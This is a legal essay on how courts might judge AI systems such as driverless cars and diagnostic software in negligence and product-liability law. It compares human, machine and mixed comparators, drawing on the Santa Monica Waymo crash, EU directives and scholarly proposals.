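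Slowing down would have cost very little. Driving 300 feet at 13 miles an hour instead of 17 adds less than four seconds. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the delay costs about two cents. By Hand's formula, slowing down is worthwhile if it prevents a $100,000 injury once in every five million trips past the school. The chance that a child runs out at drop-off time is surely higher than that, and this car had no passenger to delay.

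Waymo could reply that the speed limit where the car hit her was 25 miles an hour, and that plenty of people drive past schools faster than 17. Billy Riggs, who directs a program on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have done much more harm. This is a good defense if the car is compared with the average driver, but a weaker one if it is compared with a careful driver, because a speed limit is a maximum and a jury can find that the conditions called for a lower speed.

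The limit may not help Waymo much either. The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mile-an-hour zone. Newton (2026) infers in a local news report, *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. At 17 miles an hour, a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. But the Waymo had recently turned at a stop sign and may still have been accelerating, so the inference is likely but not certain. If the car broke the limit, the child's lawyers could argue that at 15 it would have stopped in time.

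Ignoring the car's quicker reactions would be unfair. If a careful person would have driven at 13 miles an hour, a car that starts braking in 0.7 seconds could do about 15.5 and still stop in the same distance. Holding it to 13 would slow it down without making children any safer than they would be with a careful driver. Even with that allowance, the car's 17 miles an hour was too fast to match a careful driver's stopping distance.

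Newton says the NTSB concluded that the car did not behave recklessly, but the NTSB's own account gives no probable cause and leaves every aspect of the crash under investigation. NHTSA is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to speed limits. It is also examining what Waymo did after the impact. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion yet.

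### Inferring fault from what a machine did

People can reasonably disagree about what a careful driver would have done in Santa Monica, but sometimes a machine does something so plainly wrong that there is no room for reasonable disagreement. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposes a rule for such cases in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The article is about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots and software agents.

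Ramakrishnan thinks courts should ask whether the developer took reasonable care, not whether the model did. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat because it looked up the answer in an unreliable database the developer had connected to it. It may have been sensible for the chatbot to rely on the database, but the developer could still have been careless in supplying it. A court that judged only the chatbot's conduct would miss this.

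But it is hard for an outsider to prove that a developer was careless. The evidence is technical, and the developer's staff understand it better than almost anyone. Many independent experts used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models. Ramakrishnan expects the cost of overcoming these obstacles to reduce settlements and stop some victims from suing.

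Under the proposed "behavioral malfunction" doctrine, a jury could infer that a developer had been careless if the victim showed that the developer's model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, even without other evidence of carelessness. The developer could try to persuade the jury otherwise, for instance with records of its safety testing. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care. The doctrine extends an old rule, *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident of a kind that ordinarily happens because someone was careless.

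Under one definition, a model malfunctions when it does something that would be a crime or a deliberate civil wrong, such as fraud, if a person did it. Under another, it malfunctions when it violates a clear expectation of safety. Both definitions cover a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, or one that confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting against him, after which he kills her. People suing OpenAI have made similar allegations.

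Ramakrishnan would also use the comparison to require developers to take care not to release agents whose conduct would be fraud if a person did it. Negligence law rarely requires anyone to avoid causing a purely financial loss, so a developer whose sales agent defrauded a customer might otherwise owe nothing, however carelessly it had tested the agent. A 2023 decision by New York's highest court gives this proposal some support. It let a fraud victim sue a bank for failing to supervise an employee who the bank knew, or should have known, might commit the fraud.

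The article leaves driverless cars aside, but the same inference would fit some of their mistakes. Drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children off. KQED reports that school officials in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases in late 2025 of Waymo cars illegally passing one, although Riggs thinks Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. If one of these cars injured a child while passing a stopped bus, a video of the crash should be enough to get the family's case to a jury. A video of the Santa Monica crash might not be enough, because driving at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone is legal.

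In medicine, the inference would help a patient if the software missed a tumor that any radiologist would notice at a glance, but not if the tumor was too faint for people to see, even if most other software would have found it.

Ramakrishnan rejects the more obvious method of comparing a model's error rate with that of competent people. If nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, their error rate is largely the model's own, so the model can hardly ever fall below the standard. Some systems also have no human counterpart. No profession does the same job as a general-purpose assistant that runs a house, so if the assistant makes a mistake and the house burns down, there is no human error rate to compare with. Choosing other AI systems for the comparison is no easier, since a court would have to decide whether they should share the assistant's design, computing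 power or tasks.

These problems are serious for general-purpose assistants but less so for driving and breast screening, where many people still do the same task without AI and researchers have measured their error rates. Those rates will go out of date as fewer people work unaided. A court in 2040 might have to compare a new machine with the error rates of radiologists who retired years earlier.

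### Harm that no person could have prevented

The main objection to comparing the machine with a careful human is that this excuses harm a better machine would have avoided. Suppose a child runs out 110 feet ahead of a driverless car going 40 miles an hour. The car can stop in that distance when its software works, but a human driver could not. If a software fault makes the car brake late and hit the child, the company owes nothing under this standard, because a careful human would have hit the child too.

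The same thing could have happened in Santa Monica. If Waymo's car had hit the girl at 13 miles an hour instead of 6, the impact would have had nearly five times the energy, but the car would still have done better than the company's modeled human. A company that only had to beat that model would have no legal reason to fix whatever had made the impact worse.

If a company's machines are judged against a careful human, liability gives it no reason to prevent accidents that a person could not have avoided, and the resulting harm grows with the size of its fleet. Suppose a software update would cost $2 million and prevent 20 collisions a year, each of which does $500,000 of harm and none of which a person could have avoided. Hand's formula clearly favors the update, because it would prevent $10 million of harm a year. Under a human comparator, the company is not liable for any of the 20 collisions,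 so it saves $2 million by leaving the software alone. As machines improve, a growing share of their remaining accidents will be of this kind, and fewer of their victims will be able to recover damages.

The Department for Transport's argument that a higher standard would delay safer cars applies to licensing, so it does not resolve this objection. An overly strict licensing test can lead to deaths by keeping safer cars off the road, but a car that falls short of a liability standard can stay on the road while its maker pays for the harm. Very high damages could still discourage a company from launching a car, but the maker of a car much safer than human drivers would have few accidents to pay for. A government could therefore license cars that match a careful driver and still require their makers to pay for accidents that a better machine would have avoided.

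Courts could also keep the human comparator but make it stricter. A court could treat a car's fast reactions and all-round sensors like the truck driver's special skill in *Dakter*, and ask what a careful driver with those abilities would have done. The company whose software braked late would then be liable, since a careful driver who could react in half a second would have stopped. In Santa Monica, the court would ask how fast such a driver would have gone past the queue of cars.

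This version still judges each machine by the abilities it has. If a company fits slow sensors to save money and its car hits a child, the car meets the standard because a careful driver with the same sensors would have hit the child too. To find the company at fault, a court has to ask whether the car should have had better sensors, and comparing the car to a human driver can't answer that.

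## Judging the machine against other machines

A court deciding whether a driverless car should have had better sensors has to compare it with a car that has them. Under a reasonable-machine standard, a machine is at fault if a reasonable machine doing the same task would have avoided the harm. Machines differ, so the court first has to choose which one counts as reasonable.

Suppose five companies run driverless taxis in a city. At 30 miles an hour, their cars need 60, 73, 75, 80 and 95 feet to stop for a child. A girl runs out 72 feet ahead of the car that needs 80, and it hits her. Its maker could have fitted a $400 sensor that would have let it stop in 70 feet.

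| Comparator | Stops within | Would have stopped? | Maker at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human who reacts in 1.5 seconds | 111 feet | No | No |
| Best car on the market | 60 feet | Yes | Yes |
| Typical car on the market | 75 feet | No | No |
| Same car with the $400 sensor | 70 feet | Yes | Yes, if the sensor was worth its cost |

If the court compares each car with the best one, the other four companies pay whenever the best car would have stopped and theirs did not, which gives them a strong reason to catch up. But one company's cars may be best at night and another's at intersections. If the court picks whichever car would have avoided the particular accident, even the safest company will often lose, because no company makes a car that combines all these strengths.

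If each car is judged against the typical car, a whole industry can leave out a cheap sensor without anyone being at fault. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand refused to let tug owners excuse their lack of working radios by pointing to industry custom. The typical car is also a poor standard if three of five companies buy their software from the same supplier, because a flaw in that software then becomes normal.

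Comparing the car with a safer version of itself avoids both problems, and it works even if only one company makes driverless cars. It also takes cost into account. If a $400 sensor would stop one car in 100 from causing a $100,000 injury, it saves an average of $1,000 a car, so the maker should have fitted it.

### The same car with one change

American courts already compare products with alternative designs in many design-defect cases. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement on product liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The victim normally has to show that the alternative was feasible when the company sold the product and that it would have prevented or reduced the injury.

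The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how a machine comparator differs from a human one. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she crossed a road at night. The car had lidar, a laser sensor that works in the dark, and it reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, early enough to stop. But Uber had disabled the automatic braking and was relying on a human operator, who was watching a TV show on her phone. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's relatives. Had the case gone to trial, a human comparator would have led to an argument about how well a driver could have seen her, whereas the alternative design was the same car with its automatic braking switched on.

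In the Santa Monica crash, the alternative could be a rule in Waymo's software limiting the car to 15 miles an hour outside a school at drop-off time. By the rough calculation above, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl. Her lawyers would need to prove only that the rule was feasible and worth a few seconds' delay, not how fast a careful person would have driven.

Diagnostic software makes the test harder to apply, because a victim can almost always point to a design that would have caught her tumor. Most such software gives each scan a score and flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold would have flagged her scan, but it would also have flagged more healthy patients. Suppose that in 10,000 scans a lower threshold would find three more cancers, each worth $100,000 to catch early, and send 200 more healthy patients for $2,000 biopsies. The change would save $300,000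 and cost $400,000, so the maker was right to reject it. If it led to only 100 extra biopsies, it would cost $200,000, and the maker should have adopted it. A court therefore has to weigh the alternative design's effects on all patients, not just the one who is suing.

Other improvements require more than changing one setting. Suppose a developer could have avoided missing a woman's tumor only by training the software on more scans of women with dense breasts. Her expert may have to train a second system to prove that the extra scans would have helped, and that system might find her tumor but miss another patient's.

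The easiest alternative to test is often the company's own next version, since an engineer can run it on the data the car recorded before the crash. US federal courts generally do not let a victim use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, because companies might hesitate to improve their products. The victim can use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the company denies this, but must still show that the company could have made it before the accident.

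### What technical standards prove

A company may answer that its product met every technical standard, the agreed ways of doing something that are often written by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed a fairly small set of reported American decisions and found that meeting a standard almost never settles a case, and that failing to meet one is rarely enough to lose it.

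Standards serve mainly as evidence. A victim can use a standard to show that a safer design was feasible, since engineers are unlikely to recommend one that nobody could build. A standard can also show what the industry knew at the time, if it predates the accident. A court may disregard a standard written for someone other than the defendant, such as a workplace rule for employers in a claim against a manufacturer.

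Hurwitz and Lu think courts will be especially reluctant to treat compliance with AI standards as a complete defense. Standards for most technologies came after years of accidents had shown what went wrong, while AI standards are arriving before engineers have settled on common methods. Meeting a standard that requires a car to detect pedestrians at 150 feet in daylight proves little about a crash at night.

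Regulators can give standards more weight than courts do. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system complies with the Act's requirements if it meets officially recognized standards covering them. This presumption does not apply to claims for compensation. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent body set up by the European Commission, proposed that a company that broke a safety rule should have to prove that the breach did not cause the harm. This would apply only if lawmakers had adopted the rule. The group decided against presuming that companies that followed the rules were blameless, partly because the technology changes faster than the rules do.

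### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. Like the 1985 directive, it requires no proof of fault, but it explicitly counts software as a product. According to the preamble, this covers AI systems, including those that customers use over the internet without installing them.

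A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large may expect, not what the victim expected. They must also consider, among other things, the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, safety rules, recalls and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer that designs software capable of developing unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

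The directive does not specify whether the public may expect a driverless car to match a careful driver, other driverless cars or neither. The standard could be unreasonably strict if people expect the car never to crash, or as lenient as a comparison with a human driver if courts take people's own driving as the guide.

Under European Union product liability law, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, whether the better one came out before or after it. Likewise, an update does not by itself make the earlier version defective. The best system on the market is therefore not automatically the standard for judging others. The EU's reasons are consumer choice and easier access to new technology. A cheaper car with weaker sensors can stay on sale if it is still as safe as people are entitled to expect.

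But the words "sole reason" still allow a victim to use a better version as part of her evidence. A car running version 4 of its software might brake too late for a child when version 5 would have stopped. If version 5 came out a month after the accident, its release does not prove that version 4 was defective. The victim has a stronger case if the company had finished version 5 a year earlier and could have installed it overnight. A company can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect is due to a lack of updates that were needed to keep the product safe and that the company could have supplied.

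She still has to show that version 4 fell below the safety people may expect. The timing rule helps her, because courts judge expectations as of the moment a product left the manufacturer's control, and a company that can update a car's software still controls the car. A driverless taxi that the company updates every month therefore has to meet this year's expectations, even if the car is five years old.

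Companies can also still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge while they controlled the product. The Expert Group had recommended abolishing this defense for emerging digital technologies, because a company that sells software whose behavior it cannot fully predict knows that surprises are likely.

### Which mistakes are defects

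*How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?* (Borghetti 2019), written while the old directive was in force, discusses the problem of showing that AI is defective. A bottle that explodes is plainly defective, but software that misses a tumor is harder to classify. If the developer's tests found that it misses eight cancers in 100, it can miss one even when nothing in the program has broken.

Buiten argues in *Product Liability for Defective AI* (2023) that courts need to determine an acceptable failure rate for autonomous systems and should weigh the risks and benefits of each design, much as American courts do. But a failure rate does not show which failures are unacceptable. If a court decides that software should miss no more than five cancers in 100 and this software misses eight, three of the eight patients have suffered from the defect, but nobody can tell which three. The court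 could compensate all eight, none of them, or each for three-eighths of the loss.

The directive makes some of these cases easier to prove. Courts must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the company failed to hand over relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the victim has to show only that a defect is likely, and she can establish the difficulty without explaining how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

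This helps a passenger whose car drives into a wall more than a patient whose faint tumor was missed, who has to show that a defect is likely even though software working as intended would also miss some tumors. The Expert Group had proposed going further by making the company prove that its product was not defective if the victim would have disproportionate difficulty establishing how safe it should have been. A study for the European Parliament (2025) criticizes the directive for its concept of a defect and for failing to compensate victims.

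### A reasonable algorithm

Defect law judges the product, but a court could instead judge the software's decision, as it judges a doctor's. The legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn has developed this idea over several years. She began by observing that very different rules apply to a physician's wrong diagnosis and a program's, even when the diagnosis is the same, because lawyers traditionally saw algorithms as "mere tools".

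Somebody then has to decide which software a court should treat as a product and which it should treat more like a person. *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2019) rejects autonomy, meaning how far the software acts without human direction, as the dividing line and looks instead at the purposes of product liability. *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) concludes that negligence law's test of reasonableness can generally apply to self-learning algorithms too, and proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that allows for the differences between algorithms and people.

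A court using such a standard might expect a program to check a prescription against every known drug interaction, which no doctor could do from memory, but not to notice that the patient looks frightened. The company would still pay the damages, since software has no money and cannot be deterred by a lawsuit. The standard simplifies the question for a patient who knows what the software recommended but not how its developer built it. But a judge still has to choose a comparator to determine what a reasonable program would have recommended.

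### People first, then machines

The Expert Group proposed a rule for choosing in cases of vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit at work. The group thought a hospital should not escape liability by replacing a surgeon with a robot, so it proposed making the hospital liable for the robot as it would be for the surgeon. But an employer is usually liable only if the employee did something wrong, so a court needs a way to decide whether a robot did.

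The experts thought the most convincing answer was to judge the machine by the standard for human workers until machines become better than people at preventing harm. After that, a court would compare it with similar technology on the market that the hospital could be expected to use. They cited Abbott's 2018 article on this point. They discussed the question in depth but reached no final conclusion.

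One example is the length of a surgical cut. If a robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made, it is easy to show that something went wrong. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, the patient's claim depends on whether the hospital should have bought a better robot. A court would decide that the same way it would decide whether the hospital should have bought a better X-ray machine, and a hospital that could not reasonably afford the better robot would win.

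In another of the group's examples, a hospital takes every possible precaution, but its surgical robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen. The hospital should still pay. It would therefore be liable for an excellent robot that malfunctions, but not necessarily for a mediocre one that works normally. The law treats staff the same way. A hospital pays when a good surgeon has a careless moment, but it is not at fault merely because a better surgeon works elsewhere.

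Judging a machine only against other machines can lower the standard of care, just as judging people against a machine can. If every program on the market misses some tumors that any radiologist would notice, a patient with one of those tumors loses her claim. A court could protect her by comparing the program with both other programs and radiologists, and finding it at fault if it fell below either standard.

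The report was only advice. The new directive covers manufacturers and others who supply products, but each country's law still governs a hospital's liability for its own negligence or for its staff.

### Everyone's average

In *Reasonable AI* (2025), Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, combines people and machines in one comparator for judging AI. He argues that a human standard is too low because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. But comparing AI only with other AI is often impossible, he says, because too few systems do the same task to provide a meaningful baseline. He also opposes strict liability, which he thinks would discourage innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage.

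Under his mixed comparator, an AI system is negligent if it causes injury more often than everyone who does the task, people and machines together. Call the human rate H, the rate for existing AI A, and AI's share of the activity s. The bar is then

bar = (1 − s) × H + s × A

If people crash four times per million miles and existing AI crashes twice, the average a new system must beat is 3.9 when AI drives 5 percent of the miles. A new system that crashes three times per million miles passes until AI drives half the miles. The table assumes that the new system drives too few miles to affect the average.

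| AI's share of miles | Bar (crashes per million miles) | New system with 3 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 | Passes |
| 25% | 3.5 | Passes |
| 60% | 2.8 | Negligent |
| 80% | 2.4 | Negligent |

Diamantis claims that this standard works even when very few algorithms exist, encourages companies to release all the algorithms that make people safer and no others, and becomes more demanding as AI improves and spreads.

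The first claim holds, but only because the standard is at first almost the same as a human one. In Teoh and colleagues' study, people drove more than 4,000 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars, so including Waymo lowers the average crash rate by less than a thousandth of a crash per million miles.

The standard would also be cheap to apply. A state could calculate the threshold once a year, and victims would not need engineers to explain each crash. In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis says states would probably adopt the standard by legislation, because they collect much of the data.

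### Inexcusable mistakes by safe machines

The interviewer asked whether a company would owe nothing if its car malfunctioned and killed someone, as long as the system met the standard. Diamantis replied that if the AI produces fewer accidents than the baseline, "the answer is yes".

A good overall record does not excuse a person's mistake in negligence law. A driver with a clean 30-year record who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian is liable for that accident. Under the mixed comparator, the maker of a driverless car that made the same mistake would not be liable if the rest of the fleet had driven well. The engineer Philip Koopman told a congressional committee about a robotaxi that ran into a stopped bus in San Francisco in 2023 (Koopman, 2023). A passenger hurt in that collision would have a strong claim against a human driver, but under the mixed comparator her claim would depend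 on whether the company's cars had crashed often elsewhere.

The standard is also too harsh on a company whose system fails it. The company is liable for every accident the system causes, even when a child runs out too close to the car for any driver or machine to stop.

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, think a driverless car needs more than a better average safety record. Their criteria for acceptable safety also include avoiding negligent driving and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Diamantis's test could likewise be one of several conditions. A company would then be liable if its fleet fell below the test's standard, or if a careful driver or a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the particular crash. But meeting the standard would no longer give a company the protection from lawsuits that Diamantis thinks innovation needs.

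### Different roads and different patients

The bar also depends on what counts as the same activity. People may crash twice per million miles on quiet suburban roads and six times in a crowded city center, for an average of four. A system that drives only in the suburbs and crashes three times per million miles beats that average, even though it crashes 50 percent more often than people do there. A system that drives only in the city center and crashes five times per million miles fails, even though it is safer than the drivers it replaces.

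According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's lead over human drivers was about twice as large in Los Angeles as in San Francisco. Waymo would easily pass a comparison with human drivers in both cities, but a company with a smaller lead could pass on its national record while endangering people in one place.

Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, describes an AI driver that has fewer accidents than people until it meets an unfamiliar road sign, perhaps in a new country. A person might stop and ask a pedestrian what the sign means, while the AI might drive on and crash. If such signs are rare, these crashes barely affect the AI's average accident rate.

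Patients face the same problem. The hypothetical screening machine described earlier found more cancers overall than radiologists did, so it would pass. But it did worse than radiologists for patients who did not resemble its training data, and those patients would lose their claims because it did well for everybody else.

A court could calculate a separate bar for each city or group of patients, but it would have less data for each. Suppose the bar in one city is 3.9 crashes per million miles, so a fleet that drives 10 million miles there may have 39 crashes. A system with a true rate of 3.5 would have more than 39 by chance about one time in five, and would wrongly fail. A system with a true rate of 4.3 would pass about three times in ten. Because a company pays for every crash if it exceeds the bar and for none if it doesn't, a few chance crashes can decide who compensates dozens of victims.

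### Early and late arrivals

A system that crashes three times per million miles passes if its maker releases it while nearly all drivers are human, but fails if its maker waits until AI drives most of the miles. The early bar is lower because a system that crashes three times instead of four probably replaces a worse driver. But the lower bar applies when the technology is newest and companies know least about how it fails, and crash victims in those years get no compensation.

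Once AI does most of the driving, the bar can keep out systems that would still make the roads safer. Suppose that cars drive 100 million miles a year. People drive 20 million of them and crash 80 times, and existing AI drives the other 80 million and crashes 160 times, for a total of 240 crashes. The newcomer that crashes three times per million miles takes over 10 million miles. If it takes them from people, the total falls to 230. If it takes them from existing AI, the total rises to 250. Diamantis's standard makes the newcomer liable for its crashes in both cases, even though it makes the roads safer in the first. When AI drives only 5 percent of the miles, the newcomer could replace a better AI and cause more crashes, and its maker would owe nothing.

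His claim that the standard encourages companies to release "all and only" the algorithms that make people safer therefore holds only in some markets. A company that fails the test can still release its system and pay for the harm, but it would compete with older companies that don't have to pay for the harm they cause.

The standard also puts little pressure on a company with no AI competitors, because the company's own record counts toward the average it is judged against. If its cars drive 99 percent of the miles and crash 3.5 times per million miles, while people crash four times, the average is 3.505 and the company passes. It would pass at any share below 100 percent, as long as its cars were slightly better than the remaining human drivers. At 100 percent it would be judged only against itself and could never fail. To hold the company to a higher standard, a victim would need another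 argument, such as that it could have fitted a better sensor.

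## Whether people and machines should have separate standards

A court that judges driverless cars against other driverless cars still has to decide how to judge human drivers. If it keeps comparing them with competent human drivers, two standards will apply to the same task, and a victim's compensation may depend on whether a person or a machine was driving.

### Expecting more of those who can do more

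The case for two standards is that courts should demand a precaution from those who can take it at a reasonable cost. A driverless car going 40 miles an hour can stop for a child 110 feet ahead at no extra expense, but a human driver at that speed can't stop in time. Hand's formula therefore gives different results for the two, because B, the burden of taking the precaution, is much higher for the person.

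American courts already vary the standard of care, as the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat describe in *Personalizing Negligence Law*. Courts expect of a child only what a careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience would do, unless the child is driving a car or a powerboat. They expect more of a specialist than of a family doctor, and they don't always require a small rural hospital to own the equipment of a large one. Wisconsin judges expected more of an experienced truck driver in *Dakter*, but Wyoming judges refused to do the same. Apart from children and some disabled people, courts only adjust the standard upward.

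Ben-Shahar and Porat want courts to replace the reasonable person with the "reasonable you". Suppose a 65-year-old driving at 35 miles an hour hits a child who ran after a ball. A court today would consider whether 35 was a safe speed for an average driver, but under their proposal it would consider whether 35 was safe for this driver, given his record and reactions.

Some writers distinguish between people who find a precaution hard to take and people who create more danger. On this view, someone who finds a precaution hard should have to take less of it, but someone who creates more danger should have to take more care. A driver with slow reactions may do both, so a court should excuse him from reacting quickly but require him to drive slowly. The same reasoning applies to people who share the road with driverless cars. Outside the school in Santa Monica, a careful person might have had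 to drive at 13 miles an hour where a car with faster reactions could safely have done about 15. A separate standard for people is therefore not always more lenient.

Their main example is a precaution that costs some people less than others. An accident would cause $100 of harm, and more care makes it less likely. Each total below is the cost of the care plus the expected harm.

| Level of care | Chance of harm | Skilled person | Unskilled person |
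|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22% | $3 + $22 = $25 | $9 + $22 = $31 |
| Medium | 10% | $8 + $10 = $18 | $24 + $10 = $34 |
| High | 2% | $13 + $2 = $15 | $39 + $2 = $41 |

In an example from Ben-Shahar and Porat, half of the people are skilled. If a court must set one standard for everyone, medium care is best, at an average cost of $26. If the court can require high care of the skilled and low care of the unskilled, the average falls to $23. The example is about differences among people, but a driverless car could take the place of the skilled person.

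Lowering the standard for the unskilled would leave their victims with $22 of uncompensated expected harm instead of $10, and more unskilled people would drive because driving would cost them less. Unskilled drivers would also have less reason to improve, because becoming skilled would raise the cost of the care required of them from $9 to $13. Ben-Shahar and Porat therefore consider a hybrid rule, under which a person's traits can raise the standard but never lower it. For driving, this rule would hold people to their current standard and machines to a higher one.

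The worry about improvement also applies to machines, unless a court follows design-defect law and compares each car with one that has every sensor worth its cost.

### Two broken legs

Suppose a driverless taxi and a human driver each hit a pedestrian on the same street, and each pedestrian breaks a leg. A careful person could not have stopped in time, but a well-designed car would have. Under separate standards for people and machines, the taxi's victim recovers damages and the other pedestrian gets nothing, although their injuries are identical and neither chose what would hit them.

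Courts have never awarded damages for an injury alone. The maker of an exploding soda bottle has to pay however careful it was, but if a careful waiter drops the bottle and the glass cuts a customer, nobody has to pay. A court could treat the two pedestrians alike by not holding the taxi company liable, but that would deny one victim compensation without helping the other. It could also make the human driver pay, but she made no mistake that a competent driver would have avoided.

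Some legal philosophers make a more principled objection, that the cost of a precaution should not affect what an injurer owes. Otherwise, they argue, he could draw the line between his own rights and the victim's to suit himself. Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that if a new device made a precaution ten times cheaper, victims could reasonably expect more of it. This reply supports a higher standard for machines, but it does not show that people should owe less than they do now, and under the hybrid rule they would not.

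The hybrid rule also avoids a problem that fully personal standards could create for pedestrians. If every driver takes medium care, each poses a 10 percent risk of harm to a pedestrian. Under fully personal standards, some drivers would pose a 2 percent risk and others 22 percent, and a pedestrian who couldn't tell them apart might have to guard against the worst. Under the hybrid rule, the risks are 2 and 10 percent, so no driver is more dangerous than when everyone takes medium care.

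How unfair the difference is depends partly on whether the victim had a choice. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that liability rules should allow for how much control a victim had over the use of AI. He contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a patient who doesn't know that the hospital is using AI. A patient who insisted on a human radiologist has little to complain about. The pedestrian with the unpaid hospital bill has a better complaint, but she already has it today, and insurance for everyone injured on the road would address it better than a change in the standard of care. Britain already accepts a similar difference, because a claim against a human driver requires proof of carelessness and a claim under its insurance rule for self-driving cars does not.

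With two standards, a court must also decide which one applies when a person and a machine share a task. Suppose software drives a car until two seconds before a crash and then hands control to the passenger. If the court considers only who was driving at impact, it will apply the human standard, and companies will have a reason to design cars that hand over control just before a crash. The court should instead judge the passenger by the human standard and the software by the machine standard. The passenger may have done all that a person could in two seconds, but a reasonable machine would have handed over control sooner or not at all.

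### A collision in the middle lane

A collision between a human driver and a driverless taxi shows how the rules differ. Suppose a woman is driving in the left lane of a highway and the taxi is in the right lane, and both move into the empty middle lane. The taxi signals and starts first. She does not look over her shoulder, which would have shown her the taxi. Once she starts moving, each has one second to steer back. A careful person would need about 1.5 seconds. The taxi's software normally needs 0.4 seconds, but a faulty update has slowed it to 1.2. The collision costs her $40,000 and the taxi company $10,000.

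She could have avoided the collision by doing what any careful driver does. The taxi could have avoided it only by doing what a good machine does. Courts in most American states divide the loss according to each side's share of the fault, which gives three results:

- **A human standard for both.** The taxi is not at fault, because a careful person in its place would also have reacted too late. She bears the whole $50,000.
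- **A machine standard for both.** The taxi is at fault for reacting slowly. She is at fault for not looking and also for not steering back in 0.4 seconds, so a jury might give her 70 percent of the blame.
- **Separate standards.** Each made one mistake, so a jury might divide the blame equally.

Now suppose she looked, saw the lane was clear, and started moving at the same moment as the taxi. The table shows how much of the $50,000 each side would bear in both versions. The jury's percentages are guesses.

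| Standard | She did not look: driver / company | She looked: driver / company |
|---|---|---|
| Human for both | $50,000 / $0 | $40,000 / $10,000 |
| Machine for both | $35,000 / $15,000 | $25,000 / $25,000 |
| Separate | $25,000 / $25,000 | $0 / $50,000 |

If she looked, nobody is at fault under a human standard, so each side bears its own loss. The company loses only $10,000 from a software fault that did $50,000 of damage, and it might have lost nothing if its car had hit a pedestrian instead. Under a machine standard, she bears $25,000 of the loss for failing to react faster than a person can. Separate standards put the whole loss on the company, the only party that could have prevented it by being more careful.

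The machine standard can be even harsher than the table shows, because many states deny damages to anyone who was mostly at fault. If she had not looked and a jury gave her 70 percent of the blame, she would recover nothing for her own $40,000 loss and owe the company $7,000.

Separate standards make the jury's job harder when both sides are at fault, because jurors must weigh a missed glance against a software delay. But juries already weigh a driver's speeding against a manufacturer's defective brakes. Even a driver who did not look has a strong incentive to look under separate standards, since looking takes no effort and would have saved her $25,000.

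### Who gave the task to a person

Separate standards may also reward organizations for keeping people on a task that machines do better, since a company would pay for a smaller share of the accidents caused by a careful employee than of those caused by a machine. Abbott criticizes current law on similar grounds, and Ben-Shahar and Porat note that personal standards could lead firms to prefer less skilled employees.

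Their figures show how large the reward can be. Suppose a firm can give a task to an unskilled person or to a machine with the skilled person's costs, and licensing the machine costs an extra $10. The table shows what each choice costs the firm in care, license and damages.

| Rule | Person | Machine | Firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal standard for each | $9 | $23 | Person |
| Today's standard for people, a higher one for machines | $21 | $23 | Person |
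| The same, plus a duty to assign the task well | $29 | $23 | Machine |
| *Total cost, including victims' losses* | *$31* | *$25* | |

In the second row, the firm spends least by having the person take low care and paying for the $12 of harm that medium care would have prevented. The hybrid rule only narrows the gap, because the firm still avoids paying for the $10 of harm that would occur even with medium care. In the third row, a court would find the firm careless for using a person at all, so the firm would have to pay for the $20 of harm that the machine would have prevented. The firm therefore makes the choice that costs least overall.

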